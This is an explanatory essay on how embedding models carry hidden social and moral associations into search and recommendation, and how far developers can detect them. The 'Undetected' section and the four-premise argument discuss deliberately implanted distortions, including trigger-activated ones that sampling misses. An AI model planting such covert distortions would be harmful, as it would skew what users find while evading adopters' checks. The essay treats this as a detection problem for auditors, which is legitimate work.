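# Hidden values in embedding models: how they shape search and recommendation, and whether developers can detect them

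## What embedding models are and how developers reuse them

An embedding model, or embedder, is a machine-learning model that converts an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a user's purchase history, into a list of numbers called a vector. Similar inputs get similar vectors. Search engines, recommendation feeds and chatbots that look up documents use this property to rank items by how close each item's vector is to the vector of a query or a user.

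The same vectors also carry associations about gender, race, politics and morals. *Map of Encoders* (2026), a comparison of sentence embedding models, cites earlier findings of social bias in both older encoders and those built on large language models. Such associations can change how items are ranked without the person reading the results noticing. The application's developer may not notice either, because developers often use embedders built by someone else.

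### Vectors and closeness

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on graph paper, with the first number giving the distance across and the second the distance up. Embedding models use far more numbers. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, produces 3,072 for each text. The model learns how to compute these numbers during training, and nobody assigns a meaning to each one.

Two measures of closeness are common. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count:

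cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Suppose a query has the vector (3, 4), document A has (4, 3) and document B has (12, 5). The dot product of the query with A is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and with B it is 3×12 + 4×5 = 56, so B ranks first. Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, which are 5 for the query, 5 for A and 13 for B. This gives 24/25 = 0.96 for A and 56/65, or about 0.86, for B, so A ranks first. A points in nearly the same direction as the query, and B had the higher dot product only because its vector is longer.

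Many systems rescale every vector to length 1 beforehand, so the two measures produce the same ranking. In systems that keep the original lengths, the dot product tends to rank popular items higher, because items that appear often in the training data tend to have longer vectors.

### What training makes close

Most current embedders learn by contrastive training. The developer collects matching pairs, for instance a question and a passage that answers it, or a photograph and its caption. The model encodes a batch of these pairs. For each query, its own partner counts as the match and the partners of the other queries serve as mismatches. Training then adjusts the model's weights to pull the match closer and push the mismatches away. The usual quantity to minimise is

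loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the query and its match, the sum runs over the match and all the mismatches, and τ is a small constant. If document A above is the match, B is the only mismatch and τ is 0.05, the fraction in brackets comes to about 0.88. Each training step nudges the weights so that the fraction moves towards 1.

*OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) describes a family of embedding models for text and images trained on 51 million pairs from 122 datasets. It attributes part of the models' performance to mismatched document pages that the developers supplied explicitly.

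Training reinforces any feature that helps separate matches from mismatches in the data, without specifying which features ought to matter. The training pairs therefore determine which texts the model treats as close. In *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, Baidya (2026) notes that a model trained to place paraphrases together may not place a question near its correct answer, because the two use different words. In Baidya's comparison, two models trained for sentence similarity scored competitively on similarity benchmarks but did much worse at retrieval.

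### One query from start to finish

A dense retriever is a search component that ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's vector. In an example from Modi (2026), *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1*, a shopper types "something to wear on a rainy hike", and the right listing reads "lightweight waterproof jacket". A keyword-only search would miss the jacket because the two phrases share no words.

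The developer does most of the work before the shopper arrives. The developer splits long documents into chunks, because an embedder accepts only a limited length of text, and runs every chunk through the embedder. The embedder's layers produce one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), adjusted to the words around it. A pooling step, often an average, merges these into a single vector for the chunk. The developer stores the vectors in a database alongside the original texts.

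When a query arrives, the same embedder encodes it, and the database looks for the nearest stored vectors. Comparing the query with each of several million vectors would take too long, so the database uses an approximate index. One widely used type links each vector to a few of its neighbours in a graph and follows these links towards the query, though it occasionally misses one of the nearest vectors. The search returns the k highest-ranked items, called the top-k, where k might be ten.

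Some systems add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that rescores this short list. It can reorder the ten documents but cannot add the eleventh. If the tenth and eleventh documents have cosines of 0.812 and 0.811, that difference of 0.001 determines which one the shopper can find. Small biases in the vector space therefore matter most near the cut-off.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses the same step, but the retriever passes its top-k documents to a language model, which writes an answer with them in its input. The user may never look at the documents.

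Two-tower recommenders also use this design. One encoder turns a user's history into a vector, another turns each item into a vector, and the system recommends items whose vectors lie near the user's. The matching pairs for training typically come from clicks and purchases. The developer can encode the items in advance, as with documents, and encode the user on each visit. The design also works for pairs other than users and items. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) describes an embedder with one tower for images and video and another for text, both mapping into one shared space.

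### Where adopters get a model

An adopter, meaning a developer who builds an application on an embedding model made by someone else, has three main routes.

The quickest way to reuse an embedding model is through a paid interface, where the adopter sends texts to the maker's servers and gets vectors back. Microsoft Embedding 1, announced on 17 November 2026, is available this way and puts text, images and whole document pages into one space. Cohere's *Embed 5* says the company sells its current model in two tiers, Pro and Fast. OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models date from January 2024, but Modi still compared Microsoft's new model with them on text retrieval, where the larger of the two scored 55.43 and Microsoft's scored 55.29. Adopters who use a paid interface never hold the weights, so they can examine only the vectors they get back.

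Developers have more control when they download a model's weights. Oldridge (2026) presented NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Embed, which is licensed for commercial use, in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* on 1 December. A few days earlier, the OpenSearch Project, which develops open-source search software, released its first dense embedder (Xing, Zong and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing new OpenSearch sparse and dense retrieval models*). Clipstral, from the French company Mistral, is also open-weight. Google's leading embedder is available through an interface, but the company also has a compact multimodal one, described in *Read the EmbeddingGemma 2 technical report* (2026). *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) tests retrievers from OpenAI and NVIDIA along with BGE, Qwen3 and Octen, which gives another indication of which models are in circulation.

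The third route is to use a fine-tuned copy. The adopter or an intermediary downloads the weights and continues training them on pairs from a particular field, such as law or medicine. NVIDIA publishes recipes for doing this.

Developers who can download a model's weights may still be unable to see all of its training data. Xie sorts the industry's leading multimodal embedders into those available only through an interface (Google, Amazon, ByteDance) and those with downloadable weights (Alibaba, Tencent, NVIDIA), and notes that neither group releases its full post-training data, recipes and code. OpenEmbed does release them. For most models on the market, though, developers cannot look up the training pairs that determined which items the model treats as similar.

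### How adopters choose

Developers choose embedding models mainly by score, usually on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of tests with a leaderboard. Baidya calls it the de facto reference for text embedders. Its maintainers say in *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) that the leaderboard lets businesses select a suitable model. Model makers also use their rankings in advertising. Modi, for example, announced that Microsoft Embedding 1 ranks first in its size class on one of the leaderboard's benchmarks for visual documents.

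Cost and speed also matter when choosing a model. In Baidya's tests, a commercial interface had the best retrieval results, but it took 7 to 14 times as long per query as the open models and charged for each query. The best open general-purpose model scored within 0.09 points of it on a scale from 0 to 1. Baidya's framework for selecting a model covers the main task, the acceptable delay, the length of the documents and how much queries resemble documents, but not bias.

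MTEB began in 2022 with tests of text, mostly English. MTEB's documentation now counts more than 1,000 tasks in more than 1,000 languages, covering both text and images. MTEB's *Overview* groups them into five broad kinds:

| Kind of task | What a good score means |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Queries land near the documents that answer them |
| Classification | A simple classifier can tell categories apart from the vectors |
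| Clustering | Distances reflect sensible groupings |
| Semantic similarity | Cosine similarity agrees with human judgements of similarity |
| Pair classification | The vectors capture relations such as paraphrase or entailment |

A retrieval task consists of a collection of documents, a set of queries and a list of judgements about which documents are relevant to which query. The usual metric is nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and gives less credit the lower a relevant document appears. A query with a single relevant document scores 1 if that document ranks first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third and 0 if below tenth. Other tasks have their own metrics, such as accuracy for classification. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) explains that the headline score is the average over all tasks, or the average of the averages for each task type. Two equally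 relevant documents can swap places without changing nDCG@10, so a model can score well even if it distorts which of them comes first.

The averages also overstate how well some models perform. Chung and colleagues found that the top models on the older English version ranked so high because they had trained on data from the benchmark's tasks. The leaderboard therefore shows a "zero-shot score", the share of the benchmark's datasets that a model did not train on. This score depends on developers disclosing their training data.

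MTEB does not appear to test for social bias. Chung and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the framework "does not currently address issues in bias". Nearly a year later, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* that MTEB does not necessarily inform fairness issues in a particular context. One of them, Kenneth Enevoldsen, also co-wrote the maintainers' paper. The closest tasks in the multilingual task list, Hugging Face's *MMTEB*, involve detecting hate speech and toxic comments. They measure whether the vectors let a classifier separate hateful texts from harmless ones, and a model could do well on them even if it places one group of people closer to unflattering words than another. MTEB had a new software release as recently as 1 December 2026, and outside contributors can propose tasks, so a bias test could be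 added at any time.

A high rank in the table does not replace such a test. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024) reports that models ranked higher on MTEB were more prone to bias, with a correlation of 0.77. That figure comes from one measure of bias, applied to models that are now at least two years old, and it may not hold for current models.

Rystrøm and colleagues asked six experts, five of them from one Danish think tank, to arrange policy statements on a canvas so that similar ones lay close together. They then took statements three at a time and checked whether 32 embedding models and simple word-matching baselines agreed with the experts about which of two was closer to the third. The models fell 18 to 27 percentage points short of the experts' reliability. Existing benchmarks did not predict this gap, so a developer choosing a model for a specialised field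 like this one would have learned little about it from the leaderboard. A second panel, working in English on descriptions of US government AI projects, produced a gap of 16 points. Both panels were small and deliberately specialised, so the results concern how those experts see their field.

### Why one model's properties recur

An embedding model with fixed weights gives the same text essentially the same vector wherever it runs. If it places a certain kind of CV slightly nearer to "reliable employee", every recruitment tool built on it inherits that association. So does a help desk or news archive built on it, though the association may never affect a result there. How much it affects results depends on the documents, the queries and any other components the developer has added. The developers who use the model may not know of one another, and none of them introduced the association.

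An embedding model's properties can also spread to its copies and to models trained from it. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, and new model families can start from a shared base, as Xie's OpenEmbed models do with Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Further training can weaken or change what a model inherits, so a shared origin is a reason to check two embedding models for a shared property, but it doesn't prove they have one.

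An adopter who discovers a problem cannot simply switch to another embedder, because vectors from different models are not comparable. They often differ in length. OpenAI's smaller text-embedding-3 model produces 1,536 numbers by default, and its larger one produces 3,072. Vectors of the same length can still point in different directions for the same text. In the earlier example, the query was (3, 4) and document A was (4, 3). Suppose a new model arranges all texts exactly as the old one did, but rotated by 90 degrees, so that the query becomes (−4, 3). Similarities between the new vectors are the same as before, but the cosine between the new query vector and the old vector for document A is −0.28, down from 0.96.

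An adopter who switches to a new embedding model has to run the whole collection through it and rebuild the index before it can handle any queries. This is a minor chore for a few thousand documents, but for hundreds of millions the computing is expensive, and keeping the service up during the change requires two indexes side by side. This gives adopters a reason to stay with the model they first picked.

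The maker of an embedding model can spare developers the work of rebuilding their text indexes by keeping the old text vectors unchanged in a new version. Oldridge reports that Nemotron 3.5 Embed adds support for document images to the earlier Nemotron 3 Embed but preserves its text embeddings, so developers can keep their existing text indexes. Any associations in the old text vectors also remain.

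## What counts as value-laden, hidden and undetected

Most associations in a vector space are harmless, and a retriever needs them to work. For example, a search for "rain jacket" finds waterproof jackets because training placed "rain" near "waterproof". Other associations tie a job to one sex or a policy to one party. Whether such an association counts as a hidden value depends on what it does, who can see it and who has looked for it.

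### Value-laden structure

Structure means any systematic pattern in what a model places close together. It is value-laden when it ranks people, groups or viewpoints in a way that needs a moral or political justification. The link between "rain" and "waterproof" needs only a practical justification, which is that it helps shoppers find jackets. But if a model places CVs that mention a women's college further from "reliable employee", it ranks people, and an employer who relies on it owes the applicants a reason. Some value-laden structure has a good justification.

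Values can enter a model without anyone being prejudiced. Fazelpour and Danks (2021) point out in *Algorithmic bias* that developers optimise an algorithm for some measure of success, and so treat that kind of success as the one that matters. For example, a developer who trains an embedding model on clicks on job adverts treats past clicks as correct answers, regardless of why people clicked.

People can agree that a system needs to be justified and still disagree about whether it is biased. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment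 accurately, while others would call it biased because it adds to an unjust inequality.

According to the paper, calling an algorithm biased, at least in policy or activism, amounts to demanding that someone fix it or stop using it. Such a demand is legitimate only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it, and the paper argues that most accounts of bias fail this test because they assume an egalitarian theory of justice. "Value-laden" is a weaker label that both sides in the bank case can accept, since they are arguing about whether the lender's justification is good enough.

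### Association, bias and relevance

An association is a systematic difference in how close a concept is to each of two groups or viewpoints. If texts about nursing have an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with texts about women and 0.52 with texts about men, the association is the difference, 0.08. This measurement alone does not show whether the association is good or bad.

Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias as a systematic deviation from a norm, which may be statistical, moral or of another kind. A model can meet one norm and violate another. If nine in ten nurses in a country are women, a model whose associations match that figure has no statistical bias relative to the employment data, but it could still be morally biased if a hospital used it to rank applicants for a nursing post. Fazelpour and Danks add that the same code can be biased at one university and unbiased at another,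 because bias depends on the purpose and the setting.

Relevance is how well a document meets the need behind a query. An association can help a retriever find relevant documents or make it rank them lower, and the similarity score combines both effects in a single number. The model's internal parts may not separate them either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traced differences in score between male, female and neutral versions of a document in five small retrievers. Much of the effect passed through a few attention heads, components that move information between tokens. The same heads also helped match words in the document to words in the query.

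Researchers have often used "bias" without naming a norm. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of which covered embeddings. They found that "racial bias" could mean any of these:

- an embedding space places names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words;
- a sentiment analyser changes its score when the name in a sentence changes;
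- a toxicity detector rates tweets in African-American English as more offensive.

The first two concern text about people, while the third concerns how a system treats text that people write. About a third of the papers had no apparent moral motivation and often focused on system performance instead. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

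Their survey sorts harms into two main kinds. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, as when a recruiter's search tool unfairly ranks a woman's CV just outside the top ten. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably or fails to recognise it, as when an image search for "chief executive" returns only men. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* treats the lower ranking of answers to health questions written in African American Language as an allocational harm, because it gives the language's speakers worse access to medical information.

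Thirty of the 146 papers cited allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite hypothetical downstream effects, such as unfair CV screening, without measuring them. The survey predates current embedding models, but researchers can still easily make the same error in reasoning. An intrinsic measure, computed from the vectors alone, can establish an association, but showing that someone lost an opportunity requires a behavioural measure, taken from what an application returns. Blodgett and colleagues also insist that representational harms matter in their own right, so a demeaning result counts as a harm even if no one loses a job because of it.

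### Hidden

Structure is hidden when neither ordinary use of the model nor its documentation shows it. Ordinary use shows very little because searchers see the results but not the documents that narrowly missed the cut-off.

Search tools can also hide the query itself. Tay (2026), in *When AI Search Makes Up the Query Input*, noticed that academic search products show the keyword query their AI has written but reveal almost nothing about the embedding search that runs beside it. One system Tay examined wrote document-like passages and embedded those, rather than just embedding the user's question. In Tay's illustration, a user asks whether Google Scholar is enough for a systematic review, and the system searches with a passage stating that it is not. Tay considers the technique legitimate because even an inaccurate passage can lead to the right documents. However, users can't account for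 the assumption in the passage if they never see it.

Developers of embedding models usually publish a summary called a model card with each model. The card for Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma*, the 2025 predecessor of EmbeddingGemma 2, lists MTEB scores to two decimal places for four vector lengths and several compressed versions. It describes about 320 billion tokens of training data in three broad categories. It warns that biases in the training data can limit the model and encourages monitoring and "de-biasing techniques", but it includes no measurements for any group.

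A general warning like this could appear on any model's card. Documentation reveals a lean only if a reader can learn from it which groups or viewpoints the lean affects and in which direction.

The maker of a model may not know about its hidden structure, so calling the structure hidden does not imply a cover-up. Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that bias can emerge from seemingly innocuous patterns of information processing, without any effort by programmers to include it, and that this makes it hard to identify. Such structure is inherited, whereas an implanted distortion is a change someone deliberately makes to the vector space to favour some content, without disclosing it.

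### Undetected

Hidden structure can be easy to find with the right test. Whether it goes undetected depends on who checks, what access they have and which tests they run, so a statement that "no bias was found" means little without those details.

Whether a lean is detected can depend on the checker's tests and access. Suppose a model has a lean that appears only when a question's wording reveals the asker's politics. An adopter who pays for access to the model and tries it on 200 neutrally worded questions cannot detect the lean. A second checker with the same access could find it with paired tests, which compare the results for left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each question. A third checker who has the weights could also look for political information inside the model.

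The number of tests matters too. If a distortion affects a fraction p of queries, a random sample of n queries misses it entirely with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a distortion affects one query in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no affected query. With 30,000 queries, the chance falls to about 5%, though the checker must still recognise the effect on seeing it. Someone can also implant a distortion that is switched on only by a particular feature of the input, called a trigger. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary queries, sampling those queries will not reveal the distortion, however large the sample is.

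"Undetectable" is a much stronger claim than "undetected". It means no test available to a checker with a given level of access would reveal the structure. Failed tests cannot establish that, because the next test might succeed.

### Four hard cases

Chen and colleagues give "pregnancy" as a query for which a retriever should prioritise documents about women. Associating pregnancy with women is justified here on practical grounds, because it helps people find what they need. But the association has to be judged query by query, because it can cause problems for related searches. *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) contains 118 "bias-sensitive" queries, meaning gender-neutral ones for which a gender skew in the results would be socially problematic. One is "parental leave in germany". A model that places everything about babies near women would handle the pregnancy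 query well but could skew the parental leave results towards mothers, although fathers take parental leave too.

Ranking documents about men higher is harder to defend when the query is about salary negotiation. Chen and colleagues use such a query as an example where gender should make no difference, and Krieg and colleagues include "how to ask for pay rise" in their set. Each document in that set has male, female and neutral versions that differ only in the gendered wording, so if the male version ranks higher, better advice cannot be the reason.

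The two groups nevertheless apply different norms. Chen and colleagues hold that swapping the gendered words should not change the ranking. Krieg and colleagues expect a fair system to represent the genders equally or not at all. Suppose a collection has 100 equally useful documents on salary negotiation, 80 about men and 20 about women. A retriever that ignores gender returns, on average, eight documents about men in its top ten. This satisfies the first norm but not the second, which would require the retriever to favour documents about women.

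An adopter therefore has to choose a norm and a set of queries before testing, and both choices are value judgements. Krieg and colleagues acknowledge that the person who wrote their queries and the two who reviewed them share a Western perspective.

When a question is partisan, relevance and confirmation are difficult to tell apart. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* uses pairs of questions on the same news story. One pair is about raising the US minimum wage to $10.10 an hour. The left-leaning version asks how the rise would benefit low-income workers, and the right-leaning version asks how it would hurt jobs and small businesses. Questions in the study tended to retrieve more articles from their own side. Part of that shift may be ordinary relevance, since someone who asks about job losses wants articles about job losses. It becomes confirmation when an article from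 the asker's side outranks an equally informative one from the other side.

According to the paper, tailoring results to a user is not inherently harmful, but systematically confirming a person's existing lean can entrench echo chambers. Matching the asker's side and deliberately mixing the two sides both need a political justification. The structure is therefore value-laden even where it is relevant, and whether it is also biased depends on the application. Partisan matching would be easier to defend in a party's internal archive than in a public news search.

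An ownership watermark can be deliberate and hidden without being value-laden. A model's maker can add a secret pattern to the model's vectors and later use it to show that someone copied the model. An adopter may never learn of the pattern, but it is not meant to favour any person or opinion. The watermark could become value-laden if it moved vectors far enough to reorder results and mainly lowered the ranking of documents about one group. The ranking would then need a justification, even though the maker had intended only to protect property.

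### The argument in four premises

The case for concern about hidden values in embedding models rests on four premises, each open to an objection.

1. **Embedding spaces hold value-laden structure.** A critic can reply that vectors are only numbers and that values enter when people decide how to use them. Stinson (2025), in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, examines a version of this view, the disputed claim that algorithms themselves cannot be biased.
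2. **The structure changes what applications return.** Differences in closeness between groups may be tiny compared with differences in relevance. Rerankers, filters and language models may also cancel them before a user sees anything.
3. **The checks that adopters usually run do not show it.** Adopters test finished applications as well as models, and a lean large enough to hurt people should eventually show up as poor results or complaints.
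4. **Someone could implant such structure so that careful checks also miss it.** A distortion worth implanting has to change results, and any change in results gives a careful tester something to find.

If the first three premises hold, an adopter can build values into a product without choosing them or knowing about them. These premises are about models in general use, so they need measurements across many models and applications. The fourth premise is about what is possible, so a single demonstration could support it, provided that it used checks that a careful adopter would really run. The fourth premise also does not depend on the first, because someone who implants a distortion can add an association that the training data never contained.

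## How social associations become directions in the vector space

Word embeddings, the forerunners of current embedding models, are the clearest example of how value-laden associations get into vectors. Each word has a single fixed vector, and researchers have worked out how that vector follows from counts of the words that appear nearby. Much of this also applies to models that embed whole sentences, with some complications.

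### From word counts to vectors

Words with similar meanings tend to appear near the same words. "Coffee" and "tea", for example, both appear near "cup", "hot" and "drink". The program word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, uses this regularity to produce vectors. It pairs each word in a text with its neighbours, called its contexts. Each word has one vector (w) for when it is the central word and another (c) for when it is a context. For every pair in the text, the program also pairs the central word with k contexts drawn at random. Training raises the dot product w · c for pairs from the text and lowers it for the random pairs.

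Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process ends up. Take one word and one context, and write x for their dot product. The pair occurs #(w,c) times in the text. The random draws produce it about k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times, where #(w) and #(c) are the numbers of pairs that contain the word and the context, and |D| is the number of pairs altogether. For this pair, word2vec tries to maximise

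#(w,c) × log σ(x) + k × [#(w) × #(c) / |D|] × log σ(−x)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Raising x increases the left-hand term and reduces the right-hand one. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the two balance:

w · c = log [ #(w,c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k

The long logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. PMI is zero if the two frequencies match, positive if the pair is more common than chance and negative if it is rarer.

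The shifted PMI values (PMI minus log k) can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. word2vec never builds this table, but multiplying its word vectors by its context vectors reproduces it. This is called matrix factorisation. Two words that appear in the same contexts in the same proportions have the same row, so their vectors must give the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors point in enough different directions, the two word vectors must be identical. The argument that words with similar contexts get similar vectors is less rigorous, and Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof of it.

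Suppose an invented text has 10,000 word-context pairs. "He" and "she" each appear in 1,000 pairs, "engineer" appears in 500, and each of the three contexts appears in 200. If words and contexts were paired at random, each pronoun would appear with each context 20 times on average, and "engineer" would appear with each 10 times.

| Word | Pairs with "machine" | Pairs with "children" | Pairs with "hired" | PMI row |
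|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 40 | 10 | 80 | (0.69, −0.69, 1.39) |
| she | 10 | 40 | 80 | (−0.69, 0.69, 1.39) |
| engineer | 20 | 10 | 20 | (0.69, 0, 0.69) |

With k = 1 the shift is zero, and the rows can serve directly as vectors. The cosine similarity of "engineer" is 0.87 with "he" and 0.29 with "she". The calculation doesn't use the number of times "engineer" appears beside either pronoun. "Engineer" is closer to "he" because both appear near "machine" more often than chance would predict.

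Word vectors can reflect a stereotype more accurately than direct counts of phrases do. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. Direct counts would therefore make nursing look like a male job, but in the word vectors "nurse" is closer to the female words.

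A real table is far larger than this one. Levy and Goldberg built theirs from English Wikipedia, with 189,533 words and as many contexts, and compressed each row into a vector of 100 to 1,000 numbers. Vectors that short cannot reproduce every cell, so the formula holds only approximately, and word2vec fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones.

### The gender direction

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" cancels whatever the two words share. In the example, the result is (−1.39, 1.39, 0). The "hired" entry is 0 because both pronouns appear with that word equally often. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives (−0.71, 0.71, 0), which is a simple gender direction.

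An occupation's projection on this direction is the dot product of the direction and the occupation's vector, which is also scaled to length 1. For "engineer" it is −0.50. The sign shows which pronoun the word is nearer, here "he", and the size shows how much of the word's vector lies along the gender direction.

A direction computed from a single pair of words is unreliable because a word can have several meanings. "Man", for example, can also mean humanity or be a verb, as in "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, from a word2vec model trained on Google News, and computed the difference vector for each pair. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in a set of vectors. A single direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten difference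 vectors.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, based on a simplified model of language, for why different word pairs share a direction. In this model, each word is a list of attributes, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine, and each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. These effects multiply, and because PMI is a logarithm, they add up in the PMI table. Changing one attribute therefore shifts every word's vector by the same amount, so the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen".

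This also explains why, in earlier experiments, the shared direction remained even after researchers deleted every co-occurrence of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart, because the rest of the vocabulary still carried the pattern. Deleting a few telling phrases from the training text is therefore unlikely to remove a gender direction.

In the Google News vectors, the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08, so the typical occupation leans only slightly. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked US crowd workers which occupations were stereotypically male or female, and their answers had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' projections onto the gender direction. The Google News projections had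 a correlation of 0.81 with those from GloVe, a different method trained on web pages, so the pattern is not limited to one training method or to news writing.

Gender can also affect the distance between two words whose definitions don't involve gender. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that the gender direction accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball", compared with −1% for "pitcher", a position in the sport.

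A projection of zero on the gender direction is not always neutral. In the Google News embedding, "male" and "female" both fell on the female side, with "female" further along. Bolukbasi and colleagues guessed that phrases such as "male nurse" might be the reason. Comparing two words' projections is therefore safer than relying on the sign of one.

Word vectors can reproduce the associations in their training text or exaggerate them. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) used the link between word vectors and pointwise mutual information (PMI) to calculate how gendered each word's vector should be, given the training text, and compared this with the actual vector. On average, most words were no more gendered in word2vec than in the text, but word2vec amplified the gender association of stereotyped words such as "nurse" and of words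 that are gendered by definition, such as "queen".

### The moral direction

A research group in Darmstadt looked for a similar direction for right and wrong. They used vectors for whole sentences because a verb's moral meaning depends on the words around it, as with "killing time" and "killing people".

In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) embedded questions such as "Should I kill?" and measured each one's cosine similarity to "Yes, I should" and to "No, I should not". The difference between the two similarities, averaged over ten phrasings, was the action's moral score. The same technique reproduced occupational stereotypes when they asked "Was the plumber here today?" and compared "Yes, he was" with "Yes, she was". They also retrained the encoder on religious texts, national constitutions and books from different centuries, and the scores changed with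 the source.

The group then dropped the answers and looked for a single moral direction. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), they used Sentence-BERT, a version of Google's language model BERT trained further to produce sentence vectors. They chose verbs with good, neutral and bad connotations, put each into several question templates and averaged the resulting vectors. A principal component analysis of these averages gave the moral direction. A new phrase's score is its projection onto that direction, scaled so that "killing people" gets −1.

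To check the scores, the researchers asked 29 students and 234 people from various countries, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, the same yes-or-no questions. The scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the crowd's at 0.79. "Killing time" scored 0.4. But some scores differed widely from the crowd's. "Eating meat" scored −0.6 against the crowd's 0.8, and "helping old people" scored 0.1 against 0.9.

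The direction accounted for about 26% of the variation among the chosen verbs. When the researchers picked verbs at random, the leading direction accounted for about 15%, and its scores correlated moderately or not at all with human answers. The result therefore depends partly on which verbs the researchers chose, even though nobody gave the model any moral ratings.

Several of the same researchers later helped to find weaknesses in the method. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) applied it to film subtitles in several languages and found that the scores depended heavily on individual words. "Traitors like you!" scored as positive in English, probably because of "like you". A multilingual model scored the German for "pure poison" as positive, perhaps because the German word for poison is "Gift". Negation also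 caused errors. Hämmerl and colleagues add that the method gives a score to any sentence, including one with no moral content, and that a single axis is a simplistic model of morality.

Agreement with human ratings also depends on who gives the ratings and which topics they rate. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) compared a Sentence-BERT model's moral scores with three sets of ratings. The correlation was 0.79 with the Darmstadt group's crowd ratings, 0.21 with the World Values Survey from 55 countries and about zero with a Pew survey from 40 countries. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because the model gave each topic one score and people in different countries disagree. The surveys also ask about contested topics such as divorce, whereas many of the Darmstadt questions are ones on which nearly everyone agrees. But even when Ramezani and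 Xu named the country in the text, the model's scores matched local norms much less closely than they had matched the English-speaking crowd's ratings.

More recent work suggests that language models contain several related moral directions. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six linear probes, simple classifiers that detect an attribute from the vectors, on open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each probe separated neutral sentences from sentences about one moral theme, such as care, fairness or loyalty. The probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, where a value near 1 would indicate a single shared axis and a value near 0 would indicate unrelated themes. The average for a matched set of non-moral concepts was 0.013. The moral themes therefore share a component but are largely distinct. Each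 probe learned from only 32 pairs of sentences, and Reblitz-Richardson could not rule out that the shared component reflects emotional charge in general.

The shared part may also include qualities that are not moral. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some large language models conflate moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, so that their ratings of a sentence's grammar vary with its moral content. A projection onto a "moral direction" could therefore mix approval of an action with approval of the wording.

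### What sentence embedders keep and add

Current embedders have no fixed vector for a word, so Levy and Goldberg's formula does not apply to them directly. Contrastive training nevertheless resembles word2vec's training, because it pulls real pairs together and pushes random pairs apart. If a model is flexible enough to fit every pair, the contrastive loss is lowest when

s(q, d)/τ = PMI(q, d) + a constant for the query

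where s is the similarity between query q and document d, and τ is the small constant from the loss. The constant is the same for every document, so it does not affect the ranking. The "company" a text keeps now consists of the texts it is matched with in training. Suppose the pairs match the query "experienced engineer" with CVs from men more often than chance would. Training then rewards the model for placing those CVs closer to the query, whether or not the men are better engineers. Real models fit the pairs only approximately.

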